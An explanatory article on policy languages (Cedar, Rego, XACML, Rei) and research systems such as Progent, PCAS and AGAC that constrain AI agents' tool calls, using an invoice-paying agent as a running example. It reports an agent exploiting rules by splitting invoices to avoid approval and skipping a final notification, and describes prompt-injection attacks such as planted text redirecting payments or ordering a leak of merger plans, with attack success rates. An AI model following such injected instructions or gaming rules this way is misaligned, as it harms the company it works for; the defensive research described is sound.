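# Permission languages and what an AI agent should do

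## Permissions, obligations and an example task

Access control is the part of computer security that determines who may do what with which data and services. An organisation writes its rules in a policy language, a formal notation that a program can evaluate to allow or refuse each request. AI agents now work under such rules. An AI agent is a program, built on a large language model, that carries out tasks by using tools to search records, call outside services, send messages and move money. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the user names a goal and the agent chooses the operations as it gathers information.

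Someone who hands over work in this way wants to keep the agent away from certain things, but also wants the work done on time, for the right purposes, and with a sensible reaction when circumstances change. Permission languages address the restrictions. Researchers have proposed other languages and models for parts of the rest. Deontic languages add duties to permissions, usage control keeps checking a permission while someone exercises it, and purpose-based access control ties data to the purposes for which people may use it. Each covers some requirements better than others, and a small worked task makes the differences easier to see.

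### The access request

Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale (2026), in *Authorization API 1.0*, a standard from the OpenID AuthZEN working group, give an access request three required parts. The subject is the user or program that wants access, the action is the type of access, and the resource is the target. An optional fourth part, the context, holds facts about the environment such as the time of day. A request from an agent that wants to pay an invoice could look like this:

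```
{
  "subject":  { "type": "agent", "id": "invoice-agent" },
  "action":   { "name": "pay", "properties": { "amount_eur": 6200 } },
  "resource": { "type": "invoice", "id": "1187" },
  "context":  { "time": "2026-12-04T10:15+01:00" }
}
```

The enforcement point, a component between the agent and the payment system, passes the request to the decision point, which evaluates the policy and returns true or false. If the result is true, the enforcement point may let the payment go forward. If it is false, the enforcement point must stop the payment.

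This division of labour is older than AI agents. *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014) defines both components for United States federal agencies and allows for a subject that is an autonomous service, provided that it operates on behalf of a person or organisation. That person or organisation is the agent's principal. Older writing uses "principal" more broadly. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, applies it to any entity in a computer system that receives authorisations.

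A decision point can use only the information it receives. Many authorisation systems retain nothing from one request to the next, and according to Gazitt and colleagues they rely on the enforcement point to supply every attribute the policy needs. The request above includes the amount, but no evidence of an approval and no total for what the agent has already paid that day. If a rule depends on such a condition (a fact about the environment that must hold before or during an action), another component has to look up the fact and attach it to the request.

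Under the convention called default deny, the system refuses any request that no rule covers. OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language* (XACML), a policy language whose version 4.0 reached committee draft in 2024, lets a decision point return "NotApplicable" as well as "Permit", "Deny" and "Indeterminate". The Authorization API returns only true or false, and it returns false when an evaluation ends in an error. Default deny makes mistakes easier to notice. If an administrator forgets to write a permission, the agent is refused and somebody soon complains. If the system instead allowed everything outside a list of exclusions, a forgotten exclusion would let requests through, possibly without anyone noticing.

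### Permitted, forbidden, obligatory

An XACML rule has one of two effects, Permit or Deny. A permission says that an action may be done and a prohibition that it must not be done. An obligation says that an action must be done, usually by a deadline or after some event. (XACML has "obligations" too, but there the word means an operation that the enforcement point should perform alongside a decision, for instance writing a log entry.) Deontic logic is the branch of logic that studies how these notions depend on one another. With O for obligatory, P for permitted, F for forbidden and ¬ for "not", any one of them suffices to define the other two:

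| | through O | through P | through F |
|---|---|---|---|
| p is obligatory | O p | ¬P ¬p | F ¬p |
| p is permitted | ¬O ¬p | P p | ¬F p |
| p is forbidden | O ¬p | ¬P p | F p |

Forbidding a payment means requiring that it not happen, and permitting it means imposing no such requirement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) traces versions of this scheme to William of Ockham and, quite explicitly, to Leibniz. The scheme also needs a rule that logically equivalent statements have the same status. Without it, p and "not not p" could have different statuses, and the columns would no longer match.

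Standard deontic logic, the benchmark system of the field, adds axioms. One carries obligation across a conditional: if an agent must pay an invoice, and it must be the case that if it pays then it tells the treasurer, then it must tell the treasurer. (Well-known paradoxes arise from reasoning in this system, above all about what to do once somebody has broken a rule.) Another axiom excludes conflict:

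O p → ¬O ¬p

Since ¬O ¬p is the definition of P p, this is also the principle that what is obligatory is permitted.

The standard semantics shows why the principle holds and why its converse fails. Logicians call each way a month could go a possible world, and some of these worlds are acceptable. An action is obligatory if it happens in every acceptable world, permitted if it happens in at least one, and forbidden if it happens in none. In this logic, there is always at least one acceptable world, so an obligatory action p happens in at least one and is therefore permitted. But if p happens in some acceptable worlds and not in others, it is permitted without being obligatory.

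Suppose a company gives an agent three permissions and no other rules. The agent may read invoices, read supplier records, and pay invoices of up to 5,000 euros. The system refuses any other operation. Forty invoices arrive in March, all below the limit. An agent that pays all forty complies with the policy, but so does an agent that sends no requests and leaves forty suppliers unpaid.

Adding permissions, or prohibitions on particular payments or disclosures, would not rule out a month in which the agent does nothing, because such a month contains no forbidden act. In principle, the company could forbid the agent *not* to pay, since F ¬p amounts to O p. But an agent that fails to pay sends no request, so the enforcement point would have nothing to refuse. Zhou and Zhang warn that a finished task does not prove that the agent stayed within its authority. The idle agent has the opposite problem,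 since it stays within its authority but finishes nothing.

In *PolicyKG*, Kaewsawee, Silpasuwanchai and Anutariya (2026) classified the 443 rules they extracted from five Asian Institute of Technology policy documents, which covered matters such as fees, accommodation and grievances. They counted 308 obligations, 75 permissions and 60 prohibitions. A language with only Permit and Deny can naturally express the 135 permissions and prohibitions, about three in ten of the rules. The proportion may differ in policies that a company would write for an agent rather than for students and staff, but the invoice task below also consists mostly of things the agent must do.

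### The invoice agent

A company has an agent that pays its supplier invoices. The company is the principal. It sets eight requirements:

- R1. The agent may read invoices and supplier records.
- R2. It must not pay more than 5,000 euros on an invoice without a finance officer's approval.
- R3. It must pay each approved invoice within 30 days.
- R4. It must notify the treasurer within one hour of any payment above 1,000 euros.
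- R5. It may use bank details only to pay suppliers.
- R6. It must stop when the day's payments reach 20,000 euros or when the finance officer withdraws an approval.
- R7. If it pays twice, it must report this and request a refund within 24 hours.
- R8. Where no rule covers a case, it should serve the company's interest, and it should ask when unsure.

R1 is a plain permission, and R2 is a prohibition with an exception. R3 and R4 are obligations with deadlines; the agent fulfills R3 by paying and R4 by sending a message. R5 limits the purpose for which the agent may use the data. This limit matters because, as Zhou and Zhang note, an agent may have access to a document without having authority to transmit it.

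R6 concerns conditions that can change while the agent is working. The officer may withdraw approval after the agent has prepared and queued a payment, and a check made when the payment entered the queue would miss the change. R7 is a contrary-to-duty obligation, which applies because another rule has been broken. An agent could realistically pay twice if the acknowledgement of its first attempt fails to arrive and it retries without knowing whether that attempt went through.

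The list doesn't forbid paying twice, although R7 makes little sense unless the company regards that as a breach. It also doesn't explicitly permit the agent to pay anything. In deontic logic, that permission follows from R3, which makes some payments obligatory, because whatever is obligatory is permitted. A decision point under default deny does not make this inference, so someone has to write separate rules permitting the agent to pay, message the treasurer and request a refund. Otherwise, the decision point will refuse actions the agent is obliged to take.

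The requirements can also conflict. Suppose approved invoices totaling 26,000 euros all reach their thirtieth day on the same date. R3 requires the agent to pay them all, while R6 requires it to stop at 20,000. Standard deontic logic treats these requirements as a contradiction and cannot represent them as two obligations that both stand. Since everything follows from a contradiction, it follows that every action is obligatory. The company could avoid the conflict with a dispensation, a rule that releases the agent from an obligation in stated circumstances, or it could rank R6 above R3.

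R8 differs from the other rules in how it handles gaps and in the strength of its verb. Suppose a supplier offers a discount for payment within ten days, and no rule mentions discounts. In standard deontic logic every action is obligatory, forbidden or optional, so if the rules neither require nor forbid accepting the offer, accepting it is optional. Under default deny, the agent may not accept it if that takes an operation outside the list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also allows for a gap in the normative system, where the authority has not commanded, prohibited or permitted the act. R8 fills such gaps with the agent's judgement of what is good for the company. Its verb is also weaker than "must". "You can skip the meeting, but you ought to attend" is sensible advice, but it would be a contradiction if "ought" meant "must". An agent that declines the discount has perhaps done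 less than it should, but it hasn't broken a rule in the way that a late payment breaks R3.

### Stated, checked, enforced

Three tests apply to each requirement. It can be *stated* in a language if someone can write it in that language with its conditions and deadlines intact. It can be *checked* from a record if the record's entries are enough to determine whether the agent met it. It can be *enforced* by a mechanism if the mechanism ensures what is required or prevents what is forbidden, instead of reporting a failure afterwards.

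R2 passes easily. At least on a first reading, it can be written as a rule that denies any payment above 5,000 euros without an attached approval. An auditor can check it by comparing the payment log with the approvals, and the enforcement point enforces it by refusing payments that break the rule.

The tests give different results for R3. A language needs obligations and deadlines to state it. A record of approvals and payments is enough to check it, but a missing payment counts as a breach only after the thirtieth day. The deadline makes R3 what computer scientists call a safety property, meaning a requirement whose every violation shows at a definite moment and cannot be undone by anything later. Enforcement is the hard part. A monitor, meaning a program that watches the agent's actions and can intervene in them, would have to do more than block actions, because blocking cannot produce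 a payment.

R5 is hard to check from the log entry for a request. An agent can send exactly the same request for a supplier's bank details whether it is about to pay the supplier or pass the details to someone else, and the log entry will be the same in both cases.

A requirement can pass all three tests and still be encoded as the wrong rule. R2 uses the phrase "more than 5,000 euros on an invoice", and the obvious encoding compares 5,000 with the amount in the request. The agent can then pay an 8,000-euro invoice in two instalments of 4,000 without needing an approval. The decision point evaluates its rule correctly and the log shows no violation of the encoded rule, because the mistake was made in translating the sentence into code. R6 could also be encoded wrongly, since "stop" could mean stopping only the payment that no longer has approval or stopping work for the day.

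Hu and colleagues write that policies in ordinary language may be ambiguous and therefore hard to encode, and that an organisation must test the encoded version before enforcing it, to ensure that it meets "the intended need". Using a language model to encode the policies does not remove the problem. The system that Kaewsawee and colleagues built for university policies did badly on 200 clauses from leases. It did worst on permissions, where it scored 0.038 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. They attribute the failure to vocabulary, because leases grant permissions with the words "shall be entitled", while "shall" elsewhere usually marks an obligation.

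Tests of this sort catch translation errors, but they help less when the sentence itself misses what the principal wanted. Suppose a supplier bills 9,000 euros of work as two invoices of 4,500 euros. The agent can pay both without approval and comply with R2 on any reading. If the company wrote R2 to limit the damage from a single mistaken payment, the payments are consistent with that aim. If it wanted an officer to review every large purchase, the agent has obeyed the rule but defeated its purpose. Zhou and Zhang, drawing on work by Harel and Marron on software requirements, observe that intended behaviour may be incomplete and hard to articulate before a system is used in its environment. Similarly, the company may have had no view about split invoices until it first received them.

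## Allow-or-deny rules for an agent's tool calls

An agent acts through tool calls. Each call names a tool, such as a payment function, and supplies arguments, such as an invoice number and an amount, so a decision point can check the call against a policy before the tool runs. A company could write that policy in a general-purpose policy language, such as Cedar, Rego or XACML, or in one of the newer languages researchers have built for agents.

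### Two requirements in Cedar

Cedar is a policy language from Amazon Web Services (AWS). Each Cedar policy has an effect (`permit` or `forbid`), a scope that specifies who is asking to do what with which resource, and optional conditions that begin with `when` or `unless`. Cedar's keyword `principal` means whoever makes the request, which here is the agent and not the company it works for. R1 and R2 could look like this:

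```
// R1: the agent may read invoices and supplier records
permit (
  principal == Agent::"invoice-agent",
  action in [Action::"readInvoice", Action::"readSupplier"],
  resource
);

// lets the agent pay at all
permit (
  principal == Agent::"invoice-agent",
  action == Action::"pay",
  resource is Invoice
);

// R2: no payment above 5,000 euros without approval
forbid (
  principal == Agent::"invoice-agent",
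  action == Action::"pay",
  resource is Invoice
)
when { context.amount_eur > 5000 }
unless { context.officer_approved };
```

According to the Cedar documentation, Cedar denies a request if any `forbid` policy matches it. Otherwise, Cedar allows the request if at least one `permit` policy matches and denies it if none do.

If the agent asks to pay 4,800 euros without approval, Cedar allows the payment because the amount is below the `forbid` policy's limit and the second `permit` policy matches. If the agent asks to pay 5,200 euros, both policies match and Cedar denies the payment. Once the officer approves, the `unless` clause stops the `forbid` policy from matching, and the same request succeeds. The clause doesn't grant permission itself, so without the second `permit` policy Cedar would refuse every payment, even approved ones.

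AWS used automated reasoning to prove that Cedar's authoriser has these properties and that the order of the policies makes no difference. An administrator can still write a policy that fails in a surprising way. If a condition refers to an attribute that is missing from the request, the policy doesn't match. For a `permit` policy this is safe, but for a `forbid` policy it is the reverse: if the enforcement point leaves out `officer_approved`, the prohibition drops out and the 5,200-euro payment goes through. It is safer to delete the `forbid` policy and put the limit into the permission:

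```
when { context.amount_eur <= 5000 || context.officer_approved }
```

Now, if the approval attribute is missing, no `permit` policy matches the larger payment, and Cedar denies it. A schema can specify which attributes a request should contain, but Cedar uses the schema to validate policies when someone writes or changes them, not to evaluate requests.

On AWS's Bedrock AgentCore platform, Cedar policies already control which tools an AI agent may call through a gateway, and their conditions can refer to the call's arguments. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives the example of a refund tool with a limit of "$500 or less". The accompanying policy tests for `amount < 500`, so it would refuse a refund of exactly 500 dollars. Small translation errors of this kind also threaten R2.

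### Decisions that carry instructions

Cedar's answer to a request is allow or deny. Rego, the language of a general-purpose decision point called Open Policy Agent, is less restrictive. Open Policy Agent's *Policy Language* describes Rego queries as assertions on data, and a decision can be any structured data that the policy's author chooses. For a payment of 4,800 euros, a Rego policy could return this:

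```
{
  "allow": true,
  "notify": { "recipient": "treasurer", "within_minutes": 60 }
}
```

This looks much like R4, the requirement to notify the treasurer within an hour of any payment above 1,000 euros. But `notify` is just a name the author made up, so someone has to program the enforcement point to read the field and either send the message or tell the agent to send it. Cedar's annotations are similar. They are labels, such as `@notify("treasurer")`, that other services can read but that don't affect the decision.

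XACML standardises part of this arrangement through "obligations", which can accompany either a Permit or a Deny. An enforcement point that can't carry out an obligation attached to a Permit must refuse access (webfarmr.eu, *What is a XACML Obligation?*). OASIS's draft of version 4.0 merges obligations and non-binding "advice" into one element, called a Notice, with an attribute that marks which notices are obligations.

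This could work well for R4. The decision point permits the payment and attaches an instruction to notify the treasurer, and the enforcement point sends the message, so the agent doesn't need to remember anything. This puts the duty on the enforcement point, whereas a language such as Rei, which has obligations and dispensations, can put it on the agent. The instruction must be attached to a request, so this method can't help with R3, where the breach is a payment that the agent never requests.

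XACML also enforces an obligation by refusing access if it isn't carried out. In *XACML 3.0 Obligations*, a 2012 message to an OASIS mailing list, a student formalising the standard asked what should happen if the decision is Deny and the enforcement point fails to carry out the attached obligation. Refusal can't enforce the obligation in that case, because access has already been denied.

### Refusing the next payment

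If the agent itself has to notify the treasurer, an administrator can use the same threat by turning the obligation into a precondition of a later action. The enforcement point counts payments above 1,000 euros for which no notification is on record, and a Cedar policy refuses further payments until the count returns to zero:

```
forbid (
  principal == Agent::"invoice-agent",
  action == Action::"pay",
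  resource
)
when { context.unreported_payments > 0 };
```

Suppose the agent pays 4,800 euros at 10:15 and requests another payment at 10:40 without having notified the treasurer of the first. Cedar denies the request. If the enforcement point returns the reason, the agent can notify the treasurer and try again. As long as the agent makes its payments one at a time, no more than one is ever unreported.

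The policy doesn't capture the deadline. If the agent has nothing else to pay until 16:00, it can notify the treasurer at 15:59 and satisfy the policy, although the notification is almost five hours late under R4. If the agent has no further payments to make, the policy can't make it notify the treasurer. So in a month with forty payments above 1,000 euros, the policy can enforce at most thirty-nine notifications. The agent can make the last payment and never report it, without having sent any request that the policy should have refused.

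When the policy does take effect, it can also block payments to other suppliers. If the messaging service is down, the agent can't record a notification, so it can't pay them. A long outage could make the agent miss the 30-day deadline in R3.

The administrator could instead require a notification *before* each large payment. This covers the last payment, but it changes the requirement, because the treasurer now receives a report of a payment that has not happened yet and may never happen. Preconditions work better for duties that naturally come first, such as obtaining an approval or looking up an order before changing it.

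### Progent

Cedar policies usually stay the same from one task to the next. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a system for AI agents, also called Progent, in which a language model writes a policy for each task from the user's request. Each rule allows or forbids calls to one tool, depending on the arguments. Progent checks `forbid` rules first and blocks any call that no rule allows. A blocked call can end the run, prompt the user for a decision, or return an error message so that the agent can try something else.

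The agent often learns during a task that it needs other tools, so the model can propose changes to the policy. Shi and colleagues write A(P) for the set of calls that a policy P allows. A new policy P′ narrows the old one if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

and otherwise expands it. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether logical formulas can be satisfied, makes this comparison. Progent applies narrowings automatically, while expansions need approval from a person or from a rule set up in advance.

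Suppose the policy lets the invoice agent pay a supplier only through its registered bank account, and an attacker hides text in an invoice telling the agent to use a different one. This attack is called prompt injection. The model may then propose a rule allowing payments to that account, but the solver will classify the change as an expansion, and the approver can reject it.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the data that an agent reads while it does banking, messaging, travel and office tasks. Without Progent, 39.9% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded, and with it only 1.0% did. On ASB, a benchmark with ten agent scenarios, the success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. They completed fewer with a cruder defence that removes whole tools, because it can't allow a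 tool with some arguments and block it with others.

Every expansion in these runs was approved automatically, to simulate a careless user. The results are therefore evidence that the model wrote good policies, but they don't measure the benefit of the approval step. Policies that never changed after the user's request already reduced attack success on AgentDojo to 2.5%. Attack success fell to zero when a person reviewed the initial policy and each expansion. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so the reviewer's workload might be manageable.

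Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that stay within the permissions the task requires, such as persuading an agent to favour one product among several valid options. A supplier could influence the invoice agent in a similar way by writing "urgent, pay first" on an invoice. If the day's payments are close to the 20,000-euro limit in R6, paying that supplier first may leave another unpaid, even though the policy allows every call the agent makes.

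### PCAS

Progent's rules check a call and its arguments, but some requirements depend on what happened earlier, possibly in another agent's work. *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents PCAS, which records messages, tool calls and results in a graph with an arrow from each event to those it influenced. Before a tool runs, a monitor traces the arrows back from the proposed call and checks the policy against that history. The policy can therefore require that an authorised person gave approval before the request, whereas the Cedar policy above relies on an attribute being correct.

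PCAS policies use a language derived from Datalog, in which each rule derives a new fact from existing ones. Datalog rules can refer to themselves, so a policy can follow an influence through any number of steps. As in Cedar, a denial overrides a permission. With a helper function that compares invoice numbers, a rule against paying the same invoice twice could look like this:

```
Denied(a) :-
  Actions(a),
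  is_tool(a, "pay"),
  ToolResult(id, "pay", args),
  same_invoice(a, args).
```

The rule denies a payment if the graph already contains the result of a payment on that invoice. It would also block the second instalment of an invoice that the agent had split to avoid R2. It may not prevent every double payment, because if the acknowledgement of the first payment never arrives, the graph may contain no result when the agent retries.

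Palumbo and colleagues compared agents given a written policy in their instructions with agents that had none but ran under the monitor. In one experiment, a file contained a fake notice with an order to email secret merger plans to an outsider. With only written instructions, the agent complied in all five trials. Under three different PCAS policies, it never succeeded in sending them, and it completed a legitimate email task every time. In a system that assesses drug safety, agents with written instructions made 42 unauthorised queries to a US Food and Drug Administration database. PCAS blocked such queries until the agent had registered its use, again turning an obligation into a precondition.

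The largest of these experiments used six airline and retail tasks from a customer-service benchmark, with three models and five trials per task. Successes rose from 43 to 84 of 90 trials (48% to 93%). Palumbo and colleagues chose the tasks to provoke policy violations, so the improvement is probably larger than it would be on ordinary customer requests.

The agents broke no policy in the six remaining failures. They left a passenger out of a booking, for example, or returned the wrong items. On one booking task, GPT-5.2 succeeded in four of five trials with written instructions but only two of five under the monitor. Palumbo and colleagues attribute the failures to the model's reasoning, but with so few trials it is hard to rule out that the missing instructions or the blocked calls contributed. Palumbo and colleagues themselves note that an agent may fail to recover after a denial, because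 it has to interpret the monitor's feedback and find a permitted alternative.

### Authority as a set of effects

Knowing that an agent may call a tool can tell you little about what the call will do. The same email function can send a report to a manager or to a competitor, and a provider can change what a tool does without changing its name. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) proposes a model called AGAC that describes authority in terms of effects. An effect consists of an action, a resource, any recipients and, where relevant, an amount. Before work begins, the principal issues a grant listing the effects the agent may produce for one task. Each tool needs a signed "effect contract" listing every effect a given call could have.

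For a plan π (a sequence of calls), a grant γ and a current state σ, the test is:

```
Permit(π, γ, σ)  ⟺  Ê(π) ⊆ C
                  ∧  κ(c) ⊆ C for every call c in π
                  ∧  O discharged ∧ flows permitted by λ
                  ∧  reserve-and-check on σ
```

C is the set of effects in the grant, κ(c) is the contract for a call, and Ê(π) combines the contracts of all the calls in the plan. The first two lines are equivalent if neither the plan nor the tools change. They differ in practice because AGAC checks the plan in advance and checks each call again just before it runs. The third line requires certain facts to be true and data to go only where their labels (λ) allow. The last line reserves money or other limited resources before the agent uses them.

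The facts in O, which Wei and Xiong call "obligations", are conditions that must hold before a release, such as a manager's approval, rather than duties the agent must carry out later. R2 fits this part of the test, but R4 would again have to become a precondition of something else.

The paper proves five results, each under assumptions that a real system would have to satisfy:

| Result | Main assumptions |
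|---|---|
| An agent can delegate no more authority than it has. | Enforcement points verify every delegated grant. |
| Text that an agent reads can influence its choice among permitted effects, but can't add new ones. | Grants and contracts are signed and arrive separately from data. |
| Every effect that occurs lies within the grant. | Contracts are complete, and every effect passes an enforcement point. |
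| Agents that share a budget can't exceed it together. | A shared ledger checks and reserves each amount in a single step. |
| No restriction disappears between one system and the next. | Each system preserves data labels and the meaning of the rules. |

The result about budgets addresses a weakness of separate checks, which can approve requests that together exceed a limit. Suppose the day's payments stand at 15,000 euros and two copies of the invoice agent each request 4,000 at the same moment. Either request alone fits under the 20,000-euro limit in R6, but together they bring the total to 23,000. Under AGAC, the first reservation raises the total to 19,000 before the ledger checks the second request, so the ledger refuses it. A retry reuses the original payment's identifier, so a service that recognises the identifier won't pay twice.

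AGAC's assumptions are hard to meet. Wei and Xiong acknowledge that nobody can prove the contract for an outside service whose workings are hidden, and that even one service without an enforcement point leaves a gap in enforcement. They cite a 2026 measurement of 7,973 live servers that offer tools to agents, about two in five of which required no authentication. They also compared AGAC with 55 recent systems and found none that covered all of its parts. AGAC is a specification with a reference design, and Wei and Xiong say they have not measured it in deployment.

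### Which permitted plan?

Wei and Xiong's central claim is that authorisation is the "control plane" for AI agents. In their view, authorisation limits what an agent can do, while model alignment, which means making the model itself behave as people intend, has to make the agent's behaviour competent and benign. The experiments above give considerable support to the claim as it applies to limits on what an agent may do. Written instructions failed in every trial of the merger-plans attack, and a monitor outside the model stopped it. The model still made a difference. In the Progent experiments with no added defence, attacks succeeded 6.8% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4, compared with 39.9% against GPT-4o. Progent reduced the rate for Claude Sonnet 4 to 0.5%.

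The claim is much weaker for what the agent *should* do. If a sequence of calls passes every check in AGAC, so does any initial part of it. Once the required approvals are in place, a plan to do nothing also passes, because it has no effects and the empty set is a subset of every grant. Passing the test therefore never requires the agent to make its next payment, so the test cannot enforce R3.

Ê(π) also leaves out timing. Because it is a set, it contains the same effects whether the agent pays an invoice on the first day or the twenty-ninth. The company might prefer to keep its cash longer, or to pay early to please an important supplier. Wei and Xiong accept the general point that even a grant that fixes every argument leaves open which permitted calls the agent makes, in what order, and whether it finishes the task.

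AGAC does rank plans, but only by how much authority they need. Zhou and Zhang had observed that an agent can prepare the same report on its own machine or through a hosted service, which discloses the records to another party. Wei and Xiong would have the agent choose the route that needs less authority, which is sensible when both produce an equally good report. But an agent that pays no invoices needs less authority than one that pays forty, so the comparison only makes sense among plans that are adequate for the task. Wei and Xiong restrict it to those plans, but the grant doesn't define "adequate". For the invoice agent, the definition would have to include R3's deadline and whatever the company means by its interest in R8.

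## Rei: a policy language with obligations and dispensations

Rei, a policy language from the early 2000s, can state that an agent is obliged to notify the treasurer. Cedar can't express that obligation, though a Cedar policy can block the agent's next payment until it has notified the treasurer. Kagal designed Rei at HP Labs for a project on software that adapts to its user's surroundings (*Rei*, 2002). The project divided the world into overlapping domains, each with its own policies for the people and software agents inside it. Most policy languages of the time served a single field, such as network management or database security, and Kagal wanted one that would work for all fields.

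A Rei rule gives a subject one of four things: a right (Rei's word for a permission), a prohibition, an obligation or a dispensation. Each consists of an action and the conditions under which the rule applies. One of Kagal's examples releases a man from paying alimony once his former wife has remarried. With a matching obligation added, it looks like this:

```
has(john, obligation(payAlimonyJoan, [divorced(john, joan)]))
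has(john, dispensation(payAlimonyJoan, [remarried(joan)]))
```

John has to pay while the first condition holds and the second doesn't.

The company could settle the conflict between R3's deadline and R6's daily limit with a dispensation that releases the agent from paying any invoice that would take the day's total past 20,000 euros. The next morning the total returns to zero, the dispensation no longer applies, and the agent owes the remaining payments again, although their thirty days are over. *A Policy Language for a Pervasive Computing Environment* (Kagal, Finin and Joshi, 2003) calls dispensations "deferred obligations" in one place and "waivers" in another. The difference matters to the suppliers, who might never be paid if the obligation were waived. Rei leaves conditions about time to the policy's author, who would have to write a new deadline for the remaining payments.

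Rei drops the principle that whatever is obligatory is permitted. The subject needs a separate right to perform the action, so a clash between an obligation and a prohibition becomes a clash between a right and a prohibition. Kagal and colleagues also didn't assume that subjects would always comply. An obligation can list the effects of meeting it and of not meeting it, and the subject can compare the two and decide whether to comply. The policy engine takes no part in that decision, but it can infer from reports of the subject's actions which obligations remain open.

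Ponder and KAoS, two other policy languages of the period, tied obligations more closely to the software that carries them out. *The Ponder Policy Specification Language* (Damianou, Dulay and colleagues, 2001) defines an obligation as a rule that an event triggers. For example, after three consecutive failed logins with the same user ID, the security administrator must disable the account and log the ID. The administrator can be a program, and an optional `catch` clause handles failed actions. KAoS has positive obligations, which require an action, and negative obligations, which waive one and so serve the same purpose as Rei's dispensations. *KAoS Policy Management for Semantic Web Services* (Uszok, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2004) explains that KAoS first checks that an action is authorised, then collects the triggered obligations and returns them to its enforcement components. Some of these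 components monitor whether the subject performs the obligation, and others help to perform it. Rei had no comparable components when *Semantic Web Languages for Policy Representation and Reasoning* (Tonti, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2003) compared the three languages, so its engine could report that someone had an obligation but couldn't enforce it.

### AgenticRei

Two decades later, three of Rei's developers and a fourth researcher applied the language to AI agents. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype called AgenticRei, which checks both tool calls and messages between agents. It handles each in three steps: extract, evaluate and apply.

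Suppose the invoice agent calls its payment tool. AgenticRei intercepts the call and extracts the subject (the invoice agent), the action ("pay") and the resource (invoice 1187). It also collects any credentials that came with the request and discards those from issuers the policy doesn't trust. The policy engine then evaluates the request against the rules, without involving the language model in the decision. It returns "permit", "prohibit" or "default-deny", along with any obligations attached to a permitted action. If the engine fails or takes too long, the result is "default-deny". The enforcement point then runs the tool or blocks the call, depending on the result.

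AgenticRei's policies keep Rei's four kinds of rule. A provision links an obligation to a permission, so that using the permission creates the obligation. Kagal's original report had a version of this, in which Mark lets Joan use his car as long as she fills it up. In AgenticRei, an agent may install software on a company's computers and must then notify the head of information security. Joshi and colleagues write that the agent may install the software only if it accepts the obligation, but the agent first learns of the obligation from text appended to the tool's result, when the software is already installed and it is too late to decline.

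A rule priority specifies which of two named rules takes precedence when they conflict. Each priority is itself a rule, so an organisation can control who may add or change priorities.

### The payments policy

The longest example in the paper is a policy for an agent that makes payments at a financial firm. In readable form, it contains these rules:

```
prohibition AutoHighValue
  the payments agent must not make a payment
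  if the payment is high-value

permission ApprovedHighValue
  the payments agent may make a payment
  if it presents a credential from the treasury
  provision: FileReport

obligation FileReport
  the payments agent must file a report with FinCEN
  (comment: within 15 days)

dispensation ExemptParty
  the payments agent need not file the report
  if the other party is exempt

priority: ApprovedHighValue over AutoHighValue
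priority: ExemptParty over FileReport
default:  refuse whatever no permission covers
```

FinCEN is the US Treasury's office for financial crime, and the report is one that banks owe it under the Bank Secrecy Act. The rules give the following results:

| Request | Matching rules | Result |
|---|---|---|
| High-value payment without approval | Prohibition | Refused |
| High-value payment with approval | Prohibition and permission; the permission has priority | Allowed, and the agent must file a report |
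| High-value payment with approval, to an exempt party | The same two, plus the dispensation, which has priority over the obligation | Allowed, with no report due |
| Ordinary payment without approval | None | Refused by default |
| Ordinary payment with approval | Permission | Allowed, and the agent must file a report |
| Filing the report | None | Refused by default |

Early versions of Rei also let an author set one precedence for a whole policy. Negative precedence favours prohibitions over permissions and dispensations over obligations, and positive precedence reverses both. Neither setting would work here, so the policy needs both priorities: the permission has to override the prohibition, and the dispensation has to override the obligation.

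Some of the results are surely unintended. Ordinary payments fail because no permission covers them. A small payment requires a report if the treasury approves it, because the permission depends on the credential and not on the amount. The most awkward result is that the agent has no permission to file the report. If it tries to do so through a tool that AgenticRei controls, the system will block the action that the policy obliges it to take. Joshi and colleagues kept the example small on purpose, and a few extra permissions would repair it. As written, the prohibition does not affect which payments go through, because the default already refuses every payment without approval. It would matter if someone added a general permission to pay.

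Joshi and colleagues call the treasury's approval a "dispensation", although their code implements it as a permission that overrides a prohibition. The two are easy to confuse because F p is O ¬p, so releasing the agent from a duty not to pay amounts to permitting the payment. But the distinction matters in Rei, because only a permission can get a request past the default. The approval condition is also looser than R2 requires. It requires a credential from the treasury but doesn't tie it to a particular payment, so an agent could use one approval twice unless another component checks.

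The example is meant to address what Joshi and colleagues call authority creep, where a firm gradually raises the limit on an agent's independent decisions until nobody can say who authorised the current one. They argue that AgenticRei makes raising the limit a policy change that auditors can see. But the published rules refer to "high-value" transactions without giving an amount, and the extraction step labels each payment as high-value or not before the engine evaluates it. If the amount is in the extraction code, an engineer can raise it without changing the policy. The audit record would show no change, because it identifies the policy version by a hash of the policy files. To get the protection Joshi and colleagues describe, the firm would have to write the amount into those files.

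### The treasurer's notification in the same form

R4, which requires the agent to notify the treasurer within one hour of any payment above 1,000 euros, fits this pattern well. Leaving aside the limits in R2 and R6, the company could write:

```
permission PaySmall
  the invoice agent may pay an invoice
  if the amount is at most 1,000 euros

permission PayLarge
  the invoice agent may pay an invoice
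  if the amount is above 1,000 euros
  provision: TellTreasurer

obligation TellTreasurer
  the invoice agent must notify the treasurer of the payment
  deadline: one hour after the payment

permission Notify
  the invoice agent may notify the treasurer
```

If the agent pays 4,800 euros at 10:15, AgenticRei allows the payment and registers an obligation due at 11:15. If the agent hasn't met it by then, a component called the obligation manager raises an alert. Unlike the Cedar precondition, the obligation also covers the last payment of the month, and it doesn't delay payments to other suppliers.

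The deadline line is an addition to the published format. In the payments policy, the fifteen days appear only in a comment for human readers, and the software-installation policy gives no deadline. The obligation manager does track deadlines, so it must get them from somewhere else. A company that used the format as published would have to store the one-hour limit outside the rule and keep the two consistent.

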